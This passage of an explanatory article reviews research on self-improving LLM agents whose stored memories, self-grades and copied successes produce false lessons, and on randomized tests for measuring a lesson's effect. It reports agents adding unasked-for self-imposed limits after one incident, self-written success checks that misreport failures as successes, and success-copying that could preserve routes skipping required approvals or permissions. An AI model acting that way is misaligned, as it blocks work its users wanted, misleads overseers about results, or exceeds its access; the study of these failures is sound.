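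The stored memories included a clear case of luck. On WebArena's map tasks, the website sometimes failed to load, and the agent fell back on the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere rather than the travel distance. The estimate occasionally matched the expected answer anyway, and the agent then stored the shortcut as a strategy. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the shortcut came up later.

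Other bad memories came from missing information. The agent often advised itself to use programming interfaces that the browser environment did not support or to ask the user for confirmation when no user was present. One task was a request for something to relieve jaw grinding, meaning a product in an online shop. The agent recommended seeing a dentist, failed, and wrote a lesson about gathering patient details before giving medical advice.

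Ye and colleagues therefore gave the lesson writer the scoring criteria, the browser's error messages, and a prompt that ruled out unsupported actions. The agent did not see the scoring criteria while working on a task. With all three additions, ReasoningBank's success rate on WebArena rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second, and it did not fall in the usual order. In both shuffled orders, ReasoningBank still succeeded less often than the agent without memory. Ye and colleagues report that the additions recovered 31% of the lost performance, and they do not know what explains the rest of the loss.

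### When agents grade their own work

Ye and colleagues gave the memory systems the benchmark's official scores because they had found grades from a language model too noisy. But in some cases a fault in the scoring program caused even the official score to mark a correct run as a failure, and the agent wrote a false lesson to explain it.

Outside benchmarks, official scores rarely exist, so the agent or a similar model often grades the work. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, describe a resulting failure that they call the Echo Gap. For each stored memory $i$, let $r_i$ be the grade the agent gave itself, $U_i$ the memory's true usefulness, and $n_i$ the number of times the agent reuses it. The inflation in the grade is $b_i = r_i - U_i$. An Echo Gap exists when, among wrong memories,

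$$E[b_i \mid U_i = 0] > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(b_i, n_i \mid U_i = 0) > 0$$

The left-hand condition means that the agent overrates its wrong memories on average, and the right-hand condition means that it reuses the most overrated ones most often. With yes-or-no grades, the agent meets the right-hand condition if it reuses wrong answers it marked correct more often than wrong answers it marked wrong. A system that picks memories by their stored grade will tend to do this by design. If the system searches by similarity instead, the grade does not affect how often a memory comes up, but the agent may still put too much trust in a memory labelled correct.

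To measure the overrating, Asadolahi and colleagues had three models answer factual questions and grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The reference grading differed across the models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Haiku's rate may also be higher than 31%. In a pooled set of 300 of its memories, Haiku had marked 144 as correct, but only 15 of the 300 were, so it accepted at least 45% of its wrong answers. The paper does not explain the difference. It also states that inflation and reuse rose together among wrong memories, but gives no number for this half of the Echo Gap.

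A lenient grader also hides differences between good and bad tactics. In a separate test on BIRD, a benchmark where the agent answers questions by writing database queries, the agent accepted 90% of its correct queries and 76% of its wrong ones. For a tactic with a true success rate of $p$, the recorded rate would be

$$0.90\,p + 0.76\,(1 - p) = 0.76 + 0.14\,p$$

Tactics that actually succeed 40% and 60% of the time would have recorded success rates of 81.6% and 84.4%, assuming the grader is equally lenient with both. Collecting more grades would measure this 2.8-point gap more precisely but would not widen it to the true 20 points.

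Asadolahi and colleagues used BIRD to test whether wrong answers stored as correct affect an agent's later work. For each of BIRD's 1,534 questions, the agent retrieved the four most similar past cases, along with their grades. Its error rate was 32% when none of the four was a wrong answer marked correct, and 61% when all of them were. The pattern held within simple, moderate and challenging questions, which makes question difficulty a less likely explanation, but these three groups are too broad to rule it out.

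Asadolahi and colleagues also argue that errors compound as the agent reuses its memories. Their model predicts that 45% of the answers marked correct in memory are wrong if errors compound, and 28% if they don't. The observed share was 42%. But the 28% relies on the agent's 32% error rate on questions for which it retrieved clean cases, and those questions may have been easier. Without memory, the same agent failed on 47.6% of questions. With that error rate and the same grader, the predicted share without compounding is 43%, slightly closer to the observed share than 45% is. The test is therefore good evidence that wrong grades enter memory, but not that the errors compound.

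### Checking grades with different evidence

An obvious remedy is to have a stronger model review the grades. Asadolahi and colleagues show that this fails if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the original grader. Let $V_i$ be the reviewer's score and $\nu_i = V_i - U_i$ its error. They split this error into a part that repeats the original inflation and an unrelated part, $\nu_i = \beta b_i + \eta_i$. If the system moves each stored score a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reviewer's score, the variance of the remaining inflation is

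$$\mathrm{Var}(b') = (1 - \alpha(1-\beta))^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b) + \alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\eta)$$

When $\beta = 1$, the reviewer repeats every mistake in full, and the correction only adds noise. When $\beta = 0$ and $\mathrm{Var}(\eta)$ is small, the correction removes most of the inflation. A useful reviewer must therefore be accurate and make mistakes unrelated to the original grader's.

The table below compares several reviewers tested on Haiku's 300 memories. The last column shows how much each one improved the correlation between stored grades and the truth from its starting value of 0.22.

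| Reviewer | Correlation with the truth | Correlation of its errors with the inflation | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up outside documents | 0.76 | 0.05 | +0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | −0.16 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.33 | +0.05 |

Combining reviewers did not help much because they shared errors. When all three GPT models agreed, they were right only 21% of the time.

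For BIRD, Asadolahi and colleagues built LUCID, a correction that uses no extra model calls or reference answers. It flags a past query if it crashed, timed out or gave different results when run twice. It also flags a query that returned nothing when the question expected an answer, or that searched for a name or other value absent from the question, which suggests the value was copied from another case. LUCID lowers the stored grade of a flagged memory from 1 to 0 but keeps the memory. About 90% of flagged memories were wrong, compared with 46% of all memories. LUCID missed many wrong memories, but a correction can still help if the benefit from correct flags outweighs the harm from false ones.

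The agent answered 52.4% of questions correctly with no memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 56.9% with LUCID. LUCID's improvement over self-graded memory was 1.9 points in one task order and 3.9 in the other, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. Two task orders are a small sample, given how much order mattered in the WebArena experiments. Self-graded memory still beat no memory despite its inflated grades, so wrong grades reduced the benefit of memory here but did not eliminate it.

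### A loop that updates without observing anything

A learning system can also record scores that contain no information about the outcome. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) report this problem in their own open-source memory system for agents in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*. The system chooses between ways of searching its memory, called arms, and is supposed to learn which works best. For each arm it keeps two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that define a probability distribution for the arm's quality. After each use it receives a reward $r$ between 0 and 1, adds $r$ to $\alpha$ and adds $1 - r$ to $\beta$. To choose an arm, it draws a random value from each arm's distribution and picks the arm with the highest value, a method called Thompson sampling.

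The developers examined three stores containing 459 arms and 5,657 recorded uses. On every arm that had been used $n$ times,

$$\alpha - \alpha_0 = \beta - \beta_0 = n/2$$

where $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ are the starting values. Every arm's estimated quality was still exactly 0.5, where it had begun. As the developers point out, this equation proves only that each arm's rewards averaged one half, which a mixture of zeros and ones could also produce. The cause emerged from the code. Two components used incompatible identifiers, so no signal of users' engagement with the results could reach the learner, and the system filled the gap with a neutral reward.

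The system treats a neutral score as evidence. Each update narrows the distribution around 0.5, and because the system uses some arms more than others, the distributions narrow by different amounts. Bhardwaj and colleagues drew a million samples from three distributions that all averaged 0.5, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both 1, both 10 or both 100. The widest gave the highest value 45.4% of the time, compared with 29.1% and 25.5% for the others. So the system would favour some arms over others without having learned anything about them.

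The false evidence also slows later learning. When $\alpha = \beta = 1$, one real success raises an arm's estimate from 50% to 67%. After 200 neutral updates, the same success raises it to only 50.2%. A missing outcome should therefore leave $\alpha$ and $\beta$ unchanged.

The developers then ran a controlled test of the repair. No estimate moved in 120 searches with the mismatched identifiers, but the estimates for every arm in use moved when the identifiers matched. The developers do not claim that this shows the system learning in real deployment, and outsiders cannot inspect the original stores. However, they released a simple check for whether a learner's estimates have moved from their starting values after a given number of observations.

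### Unsafe routes that count as successes

A score can also be accurate and reproducible but leave out something important. Many scores measure only whether the agent reached the goal. If the agent got there by skipping a required approval or opening files it had no permission to use, the run still counts as a success, and success copying can turn that route into a skill. Repeating the task will not expose the problem, because the unsafe route may work every time. A better estimate of the skill's effect on the score will not expose it either, because that effect may well be positive. To keep such routes out of the store, a developer has to check how the agent reached the goal before saving the run, and record that separately from whether it succeeded.

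## How copying changes what the agent tries next

An agent that copies its successes influences what its future log will contain. It stores a successful run, retrieves and imitates it for a similar task, and stores the new run if that also scores as a success. Each repetition shifts trials from the alternatives to the imitated behaviour. The extra trials can make a false lesson look better supported, but they can also expose it. Which happens depends largely on how the agent uses past results to choose what to try next.

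### One choice under three copying rules

Suppose an agent has succeeded in 45 of 90 tries with action A and 8 of 10 tries with action B. Assume for now that these success rates of 50% and 80% are accurate, and that the agent tried both actions on the same mix of tasks.

If the agent picks the action with more stored successes, it picks A, which leads B by 45 to 8. After another 100 tasks, the count is about 95 to 8, because B can't gain successes while the agent isn't trying it. In this lock-in, the agent's choices preserve A's early lead even though B is better. If the agent compares success rates instead, it picks B.

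The agent could also pick one of its stored successes at random and imitate it, so that an action's chance of being next depends on how many successes it has contributed. Let $p(a)$ be the share of attempts that use action $a$, and $q(a)$ its success rate. If each round's successes replace the previous store, the shares in the next round are

$$p'(a) = \frac{p(a)\,q(a)}{\sum_b p(b)\,q(b)}$$

In the first 100 attempts, A produced 45 of the 53 successes, so its share of attempts falls from 90% to 85% in the next round. Each round multiplies the ratio of B attempts to A attempts by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6.

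| Rounds of copying | Share of attempts using B | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 53% |
| 1 | 15% | 55% |
| 2 | 22% | 57% |
| 3 | 31% | 59% |
| 4 | 42% | 63% |
| 5 | 54% | 66% |
| 10 | 92% | 78% |

Biologists use the same equation, which they call the replicator equation, to describe natural selection. With large samples, the average success rate $\bar q$ changes each round by

$$\bar q' - \bar q = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\bar q}$$

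where $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ is the variance of the success rate across attempts. A variance cannot be negative, so under these assumptions copying in proportion never lowers the average. The agent doesn't need to compare the two actions explicitly, because B contributes more successes per attempt.

B rises much more slowly if the scoring is lenient. With the grader from Asadolahi and colleagues' database test, the recorded success rates would be 83% for A and 87.2% for B, and B would need 45 rounds to take the lead.

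Keeping old runs also slows B down. Many agents, including the ALFWorld agent, add successes to their store without replacing what is there. If the store starts with A's 45 successes and B's 8, the counts grow on average according to

$$\frac{n_B}{8} = \left(\frac{n_A}{45}\right)^{1.6}$$

B then draws level only when each action has about 800 stored successes, which takes roughly 2,500 more attempts.

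Confounding can reverse the direction of the shift. If the agent happens to use A on easier tasks, so that A's recorded success rate is 80% and B's is 60%, B's share falls from 10% to 7.7% in the first round and keeps falling.

### How chance decides between actions

The equation also assumes large samples. If the agent makes only 10 attempts per round and B starts at a 10% share, each attempt has an 8% chance of using B and succeeding. The chance that no attempt in the round does so is $0.92^{10}$, or 43%. If that happens, B, the better action, disappears from the store, and copying alone cannot bring it back. With 100 attempts per round, the chance of losing B in the first round is about 1 in 4,000.

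If two actions have the same success rate, the equation predicts no change in their shares, but chance still moves them. When each round's successes replace the last, one action eventually fills the store, and each action's probability of doing so equals its starting share. When the store keeps everything and starts with one success for each action, every final split between the two is equally likely. This second model is a Pólya urn. Its final split depends heavily on the first few draws because later additions change the proportions less and less.

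Two copies of the same agent could therefore develop opposite habits on tasks where neither habit is better, and each agent's log would show its habit succeeding often. This may be one reason Ye and colleagues found that repeated runs usually varied more with memory than without it.

### Why an agent rarely corrects its view of a dropped action

Comparing success rates avoids the lock-in from the first example, but it can go wrong when early results are unlucky. Suppose an agent knows that its usual tactic succeeds half the time. It tries a new tactic three times, and from then on drops it as soon as its recorded success rate is below 50%.

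If the new tactic truly succeeds 30% of the time, there is a 22% chance that it looks better than the usual one after three attempts. The agent then keeps using it until further failures bring its observed success rate below 50%. If the tactic truly succeeds 70% of the time, there is the same 22% chance that it looks worse after three attempts, and the agent drops it without collecting the results that would correct the record. Later unlucky streaks can also make the agent drop the 70% tactic, which brings the total chance of dropping it to about 31%. The agent always drops the 30% tactic eventually, so its only lasting mistake is abandoning a good tactic.

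Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot-stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), a paper on how people and organisations learn. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. They showed that a learner who repeats what went well becomes biased against risky and unfamiliar options, because those options are more likely to give a bad result early and the learner then stops trying them. The learner can therefore look averse to risk without disliking risk itself.

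Recommender systems have a related problem because they learn from clicks on items they selected. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated systems trained on the behaviour of users who had already seen recommendations. The users' choices became more alike, but the users were no better off. An agent with a store of lessons has a similar feedback loop unless something, such as a small amount of random choice, makes it occasionally try the options it has dropped.

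### When recording a failure makes it more likely

Language models tend to repeat text from their input. In small models, this tendency can outweigh the information that an action failed, so recording a failure may not make an agent less likely to repeat it.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. When a tool call fails, an agent's software usually adds the call and its error message to the transcript and asks the model to continue. Gumaan measured how this changes the model's probability of writing the same call again:

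$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o))$$

Here $a$ is the failed call, $o$ is the error message, $C$ is the transcript before the attempt, $\pi$ is the model's probability, and $\oplus$ means adding text to the transcript. If the record works as intended, $G$ is positive. It was negative for all six models, both in simulated tool use and in repairing short programs. Among four candidate actions, the failed call's probability rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it. When the models always wrote their most likely next word, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before.

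To separate the effect of the failed call from that of the error message, Gumaan replaced the message with a neutral acknowledgement that gave no sign of success or failure. The call's presence in the transcript accounted for 83% of the effect, so a clearer error message would do little. Replacing the exact call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect, while an instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt led to more exact repetition than any other method tested, because the model then received the same input that had produced the failed call.

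Gumaan made the failing calls by altering correct ones, so that every model faced the same cases. The figures therefore don't measure how often these models keep repeating their own mistakes. The copying effect was weaker in the larger models, and most agents discussed here use models far larger than any of the six. But if a model copies actions regardless of how they turned out, all the $q(a)$ values in the update rule are effectively equal, and the store's contents and chance determine what it tries next.

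### Whole runs and written rules

A false lesson can spread through an agent's behaviour only if the agent acts on it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents act on the experience they are given. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, they damaged that experience and checked whether the agents' success changed, using four memory systems, 13 language models and nine benchmarks.

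Agents' success usually fell substantially when researchers shuffled the steps in whole runs, substituted runs from unrelated tasks, or left only the heading that introduces the examples. Success often stayed almost the same when they altered key details in written rules, substituted irrelevant advice, or replaced the text with meaningless symbols, even when the rules were the agents' only experience.

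The clearest case was ReasoningBank, which stores only written lessons. Removing the lessons lowered the agent's success on all four groups of web tasks tested, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or symbols had little effect and sometimes slightly improved the results. Much of the memory's benefit therefore seems to have come from something other than its advice. Larger models did better overall but showed the same difference in sensitivity to past runs and written rules. On some knowledge tests, however, agents were about equally sensitive to both.

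These results suggest that a bad step in a stored run is more dangerous than a bad written rule. However, a plausible false rule may be harder to ignore than irrelevant advice or a string of symbols. In Nakayashiki's experiment, several models followed misleading lessons they had written themselves but almost never reacted to an irrelevant fact. Success rates can also fail to show changes in behaviour that help on some tasks and hurt on others.

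In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) found that keeping written rules can make agents perform worse. They gave agents ten rounds of training tasks, then tested them on separate tasks with the memory frozen. The averages below cover three models on ALFWorld, a simulated online shop called WebShop, and a set of simulated science experiments.

| What the agent keeps | Average success |
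|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Whole runs | 53.5% |
| Written rules | 49.0% |
| Whole runs and written rules | 49.3% |
| Whole runs, with temporary guidance written for each task | 59.9% |

On average, agents did better with every kind of memory than with none. But adding stored rules to whole runs lowered success in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. For Llama-4-Scout on the science tasks, success fell from 20.0% to 7.2%, below the 9.4% it achieved with no memory.

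In the best-performing design, the agent keeps its runs and chooses for each task whether to read them directly or write guidance from them that it discards afterwards. It also occasionally tries ways of using its runs that it has rarely chosen, which guards against the lock-in described above. Wang and colleagues compared this design with a version that stored the guidance for later tasks. Storing it cut Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld and by 12.3 points on WebShop. Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate fell by 3.3 and 6.7 points on the same benchmarks.

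Wang and colleagues propose that some of the harm comes from "error reproduction". A false rule influences a run, the agent writes a new rule from that run, and the new rule repeats the error. Deleting the original rule would then leave the rules derived from it in place.

Wang and colleagues have weaker evidence for this mechanism than for their finding that keeping rules can hurt performance. They flagged a rule if agents did at least 5 points worse on tasks where they retrieved it than on other tasks. In most of six settings, rules written from runs that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 points. But Wang and colleagues recognise that task difficulty may confound this comparison, because agents may retrieve both a rule and the later rules derived from it mainly on hard tasks, so they treat the result as descriptive.

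They also tested wrong rules directly, using 30 tasks in a simulated world of apps. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% of tasks without any skills, 40% with correct skills and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The gain with correct skills shows that this model used the written advice. The drop with wrong skills was about one task, so the experiment gives little evidence that wrong advice was worse for the model than none.

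### Beliefs that stop an agent from looking

A false belief can last especially long if it discourages the agent from collecting evidence against it. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 new text games whose rules the agents had to discover by playing. In one game, players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, an agent using Claude Opus 5 added a rule to its own prompt against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. In another run, the agent concluded after several failures that more valuable gems were impossible to make, and it kept repeating the recipes it knew.

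Li and colleagues compared the agents with the three best of the 21 to 30 people who played each game. In games that stayed the same between attempts, consecutive action sequences had an average similarity of 0.66 for agents and 0.54 for these people. After a worse attempt, the people set a new personal best on the next try 33% of the time, and agents did so 22% of the time. These figures describe top players rather than typical ones. They fit the idea that agents settle too early, but they don't show that the people's more varied play caused their higher scores.

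In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents wrote programs to control a two-armed robot, practised with them, and then faced test scenes arranged by a person. In 87 of the 116 tests that ended in failure or partial success, the program had stopped at a limit, rule or movement that the agent had chosen itself, typically after one incident in practice. For instance, Claude Fable 5.1 decided that the robot could reach no further than 0.49 metres with its gripper vertical. Tilting the gripper by 15 degrees would have extended its reach to 0.56 metres. Two test scenes needed the extra reach, and the program failed both.

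Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, tested the effect of beliefs directly by removing them from agents' notes, whereas researchers in the earlier examples inferred it from the agent's behaviour. Cloos and colleagues let 13 copies of an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 explore a simulated island for 30 hours without an assigned task. The model's weights never changed, but each agent kept notes. One agent wrongly recorded that placing blocks by hand did not stack them reliably and that throwing them worked better. The researchers deleted every mention of this belief, then gave the edited and original agents five one-hour attempts each at building a tall tower. The edited agent built significantly taller towers.

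Another agent on the island corrected a false belief by itself. It had recorded as fact that a certain rock could not be placed, but later placed it from a greater height and used it as a step to reach the island's highest point. One new attempt overturned the belief, but nothing in the agent's design ensured that it would try again.

More attempts don't help if the agent is wrong about what counts as success. In a simulated part of the *SEAR* study, agents practised without an outside judge and had to write their own checks for success. One agent using Claude Opus 5 built its check from 16 attempts. Three of those attempts failed, and in all three the object happened not to move. The check later marked 699 attempts as successes and was wrong on 91% of them. Because marking a success ended the attempt, the robot stopped without trying another grasp 637 times. The agent saved the check's verdict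 as a fact, and every later session inherited it.

This run scored 4.6%, while two runs with the same set-up but without the faulty check scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Scores often varied widely between repeated runs in this study, so the check may not explain the whole difference. As in the Echo Gap, the agent reused work it had wrongly marked as correct, but here the error also cut short attempts that might have gone better.

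An agent can also narrow its experience without holding any false belief. When practising on the real robot, agents had to reset each scene themselves. In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block into position, only 10 of one agent's 64 practice attempts required turning the block more than 90 degrees, compared with six of the ten test scenes. Across all tasks, practice ended early in six cases because the agent had succeeded ten times in a row. Only one of the six resulting programs succeeded on all ten test scenes, and two succeeded on just four each.

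### When kept experience helps, and when it changes little

Agents can keep false beliefs and still benefit from memory overall. After 30 hours on the island, the agents placed an average of 10.3 objects on its highest point in an hour, compared with 3.5 for agents that had never been there. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the 13 newcomers. In a contest to build the tallest tower, the groups did about equally well, although two experienced agents built lower towers than any newcomer.

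Cloos and colleagues also deleted true beliefs. When they removed one agent's notes on making extra blocks by throwing a rock, the number of towers it built fell from six to two. When they removed a second agent's technique for throwing blocks while jumping, the time it took to land a block on the highest point by throwing rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. But in a different test, the second agent placed more objects there than before, apparently because it went back to a slower, more reliable method. A true lesson can therefore be harmful when the agent applies it to the wrong goal. Cloos and colleagues chose these agents for testing, so the results don't show how common harmful notes are.

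In the *SEAR* simulations, agents that inherited a library of skills and notes gained most when they already succeeded some of the time. They gained an average of 12.0 points where their success rate without the library was between 30% and 80%, compared with 3.0 points where it was lower and 0.9 points where it was higher. GPT-5.6 Sol was an exception on one set of tasks. It scored 46.9% without a library, 42.4% with its own, and 60.6% with one written by Claude Opus 5. Its own library held many object locations and settings from earlier tasks, and in the failures the researchers inspected, GPT-5.6 Sol kept adjusting those settings after they had stopped working.

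Copying successes had mixed results in the text games. Compared with keeping no memory between attempts, Li and colleagues found that Agent Workflow Memory, which learns only from successes, raised the average best score on a 100-point scale from 54.7 to 56.1 with Kimi K3 but lowered it from 53.4 to 50.7 with Claude Opus 5. Keeping complete records of past attempts raised the scores to 63.3 and 60.9. This was the best memory method tested with Kimi K3, but with Claude Opus 5 two methods that rewrote experience into prompts or lessons did better.

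Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, found that keeping experience from earlier problems mostly saved agents time. They gave five agents series of three to five related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One version of each agent kept its conversation and files from earlier problems, and the other started afresh every time. After a quarter of the time, the agents with experience led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Experience raised the quality of Claude Sonnet 4.6's final solutions by 7.6 points, but changed the other four agents' results by less than one point in either direction. Most of these comparisons used one pair of runs, so small differences may be chance.

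The agents sometimes applied earlier lessons too broadly. In one case, very specific notes kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 working with a weaker type of forecasting model. Qin and colleagues also used a series of energy-forecasting problems to test the effect of notes alone. Each agent started every problem afresh with notes from the earlier problems, notes from an unrelated series, or no notes. Relevant notes gave three of the agents a better first solution than unrelated notes did, but those agents then made slower progress overall. Compared with no notes, relevant and unrelated notes improved the final solutions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by similar amounts.

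## Measuring a lesson's effect by showing it at random

A developer can avoid confounding by tossing a coin each time the agent is about to see a lesson. On heads the agent reads the lesson, and on tails it does the task without it. The toss doesn't depend on the task, so both groups get about the same mix of easy and hard tasks. The log also continues to collect runs with and without the lesson, whatever the early results were.

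### Why the groups become comparable

The developer randomly shows or withholds the lesson only on tasks where it is eligible, for instance because the search returned it. This measures the lesson's effect on tasks of that kind.

The misleading part of a logged difference was $E[Y(0) \mid D=1] - E[Y(0) \mid D=0]$, which is how much better the tasks with the lesson would have gone than the other tasks even if the agent had never seen the lesson. When the lesson is shown or withheld by coin toss, this term is zero on average. In the earlier example of a useless lesson that seemed to add 36 points, tossing a coin for each task would put about half of the 100 easy tasks and half of the 100 hard ones in each group, and the agent would succeed on about 60% of the tasks in each.

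The estimate is the difference between the two success rates:

$$\hat\tau = \bar Y_1 - \bar Y_0, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat\tau) = \sqrt{\frac{\bar Y_1(1-\bar Y_1)}{n_1} + \frac{\bar Y_0(1-\bar Y_0)}{n_0}}$$

Here $\bar Y_1$ and $\bar Y_0$ are the success rates with and without the lesson, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of tasks in each group. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. With 100 tasks in each group and success around 60%, the standard error is 6.9 points, so a useless lesson could appear to raise or lower the success rate by 10 points by chance. This error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, unlike the 36-point error from confounding.

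The developer has to compare all the runs randomly assigned to show the lesson with all the runs assigned not to show it. Dropping the runs where the agent ignored the lesson would bring back the kind of selection that random assignment removed.

Difficulty labels are no longer necessary for a fair comparison, but using them still reduces noise. In the same example, the variance of the outcome is 0.24 across all tasks and averages 0.15 within the easy and hard groups. Comparing tasks within each group would therefore give the same precision with about 38% fewer tasks.

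### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose a lesson raises success from 60% to 65%. A common standard is to want an 80% chance of detecting such an effect, known as 80% power, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of tasks needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[\,0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.65 \times 0.35\,\big]}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

The test therefore takes about 2,900 tasks in total. The requirement rises steeply as the effect gets smaller:

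| Success without the lesson | Success with it | Tasks per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 80 |
| 60% | 70% | 350 |
| 60% | 65% | 1,470 |
| 60% | 61% | 37,500 |

Running every task with and without the lesson, as Guo and colleagues did with their paired skill runs, reduces the number of tasks needed because differences in difficulty cancel. Even so, few developers could run a separate test for each lesson. At 2,900 tasks per lesson, testing 50 lessons would take 145,000 runs. Developers can reduce the total by choosing at random, independently for each lesson in every run, whether to show it. Each run then counts towards the estimates for all 50 lessons.

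### A coin toss for every part of a playbook

*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Randomized Block Curation (RBC), a method based on this design. The paper applies RBC to two systems in which an agent writes its own playbook, a list of lessons that goes into every later prompt. ACE adds lessons one by one, never removes any, and has the model tag lessons as helpful or harmful after each run. Dynamic Cheatsheet has the model rewrite the whole list after each batch of tasks.

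The method has six steps:

1. Grow three playbooks by running the agent through the same training tasks in three different orders.
2. Sort the lessons in each playbook into eight blocks by similarity of wording.
3. Run the agent on a separate set of practice tasks, tossing a coin for each block in each run, and show it only the blocks that come up heads.
4. Estimate each block's effect with a regression.
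5. Curate each playbook by keeping the blocks with positive estimates, largest first, up to 40% of the playbook's original length.
6. Verify the result on new runs of the practice tasks, comparing the three curated playbooks, the three whole ones and no playbook at all, then deploy whichever scores best.

The regression chooses the effects $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - \alpha_{x_i} - z_i^{\top}\theta\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

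where $y_i$ is the score on run $i$, $z_i$ lists which blocks the agent saw, and $\alpha_{x_i}$ is a separate baseline for each task, which absorbs its difficulty. The last term pulls noisy estimates towards zero. With even odds, the variance of each block's estimate is about $4\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of scores within a task and $n$ is the total number of runs. Leaving out one block at a time would take 4.5 times as many runs for the same precision.

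Pham and colleagues measured blocks rather than single lessons because a single lesson rarely has an effect large enough to detect reliably. They used 684 practice runs per playbook on AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps that the agent operates by writing code. With that many runs, the formula gives a standard error of up to 3.8 points for each estimate, so a block would need an effect of about 11 points for an 80% chance of detection.

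### Harmful lessons that the agent rated as helpful

Pham and colleagues tested three open models, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B, on the benchmarks AppWorld, WebShop (an online store) and ALFWorld (a household). They tested 19 settings, each a different combination of memory system, model, benchmark and type of feedback.

The most harmful rule sounded reasonable. AppWorld tasks end when the agent calls a function named `complete_task`, and many of them should end without an answer. While learning from pass-or-fail results, Qwen3.8-27B wrote a rule that it should always give this function a concrete, non-empty answer. The block containing the rule lowered success by an estimated 31.8 points. With the block in its prompt, the agent gave an answer on 69.0% of the tasks that should have ended without one, compared with 37.5% when the block was absent. Yet when the model rated its own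 lessons, it tagged this rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful.

Because every task ends with this call, the rule was relevant to every run and got credit for every successful one. When Pham and colleagues showed the model which individual tests had failed, it wrote no such rule. Across 81 blocks in the ACE settings, the correlation between the model's tags and the measured effects was only 0.21, though Qwen3.5-9B did mark most of its harmful rules as harmful.

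The same procedure could also produce a good or a bad playbook depending on the order of the training tasks. In one AppWorld setting, Qwen3.8-27B scored 78.4 with no playbook and 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with its three playbooks. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 100, on separate test tasks.

| What the agent sees | ACE | Dynamic Cheatsheet | All 19 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.4 | 53.8 | 54.1 |
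| Whole playbook | 51.2 | 61.3 | 55.5 |
| Lessons that the memory system rates highest | 50.9 | 57.7 | 53.8 |
| A random selection of lessons | 50.9 | 58.0 | 53.9 |
| One playbook curated by measured effects | 61.9 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Best of three whole playbooks or none | 66.1 | 66.9 | 66.4 |
| Full RBC | 67.2 | 66.5 | 66.9 |

Choosing lessons by the systems' own ratings worked no better than choosing them at random, but choosing them by measured effect worked much better on ACE. With the first playbook from the pass-or-fail AppWorld setting, the agent scored 31.2 when it saw the whole playbook and 81.0 when it saw only the blocks with positive estimated effects, which made up 8% of the text.

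But most of RBC's overall gain comes from the final check, and a developer can get nearly all of it without measuring any blocks. Choosing the best option among three whole playbooks and no playbook scored 66.4, half a point below the full method. Curation helped most where every whole playbook was harmful and where playbooks had grown long. After up to ten passes through the training tasks on ACE, RBC led the best whole playbook by an average of 3.1 points. It added nothing on Dynamic Cheatsheet, where each rewrite blends the lessons together. In two settings there, both methods chose a playbook that did worse on the test tasks than using no playbook, by as much as 7.1 points. Pham and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the practice tasks and the test tasks.

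On AppWorld, the full method takes about 4,600 runs, compared with about 2,000 for choosing among whole playbooks. Averaged over the ACE settings, it used 348 million more tokens before deployment and saved 28,000 tokens per task afterwards, so it would make up the difference after roughly 12,000 tasks. The method also needs practice tasks with a reliable score. When the researchers replaced AppWorld's score with a language model's judgement of whether the agent had met its goal, the selection failed on two settings with every judging prompt they tried.

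### Testing lessons while the agent is still learning

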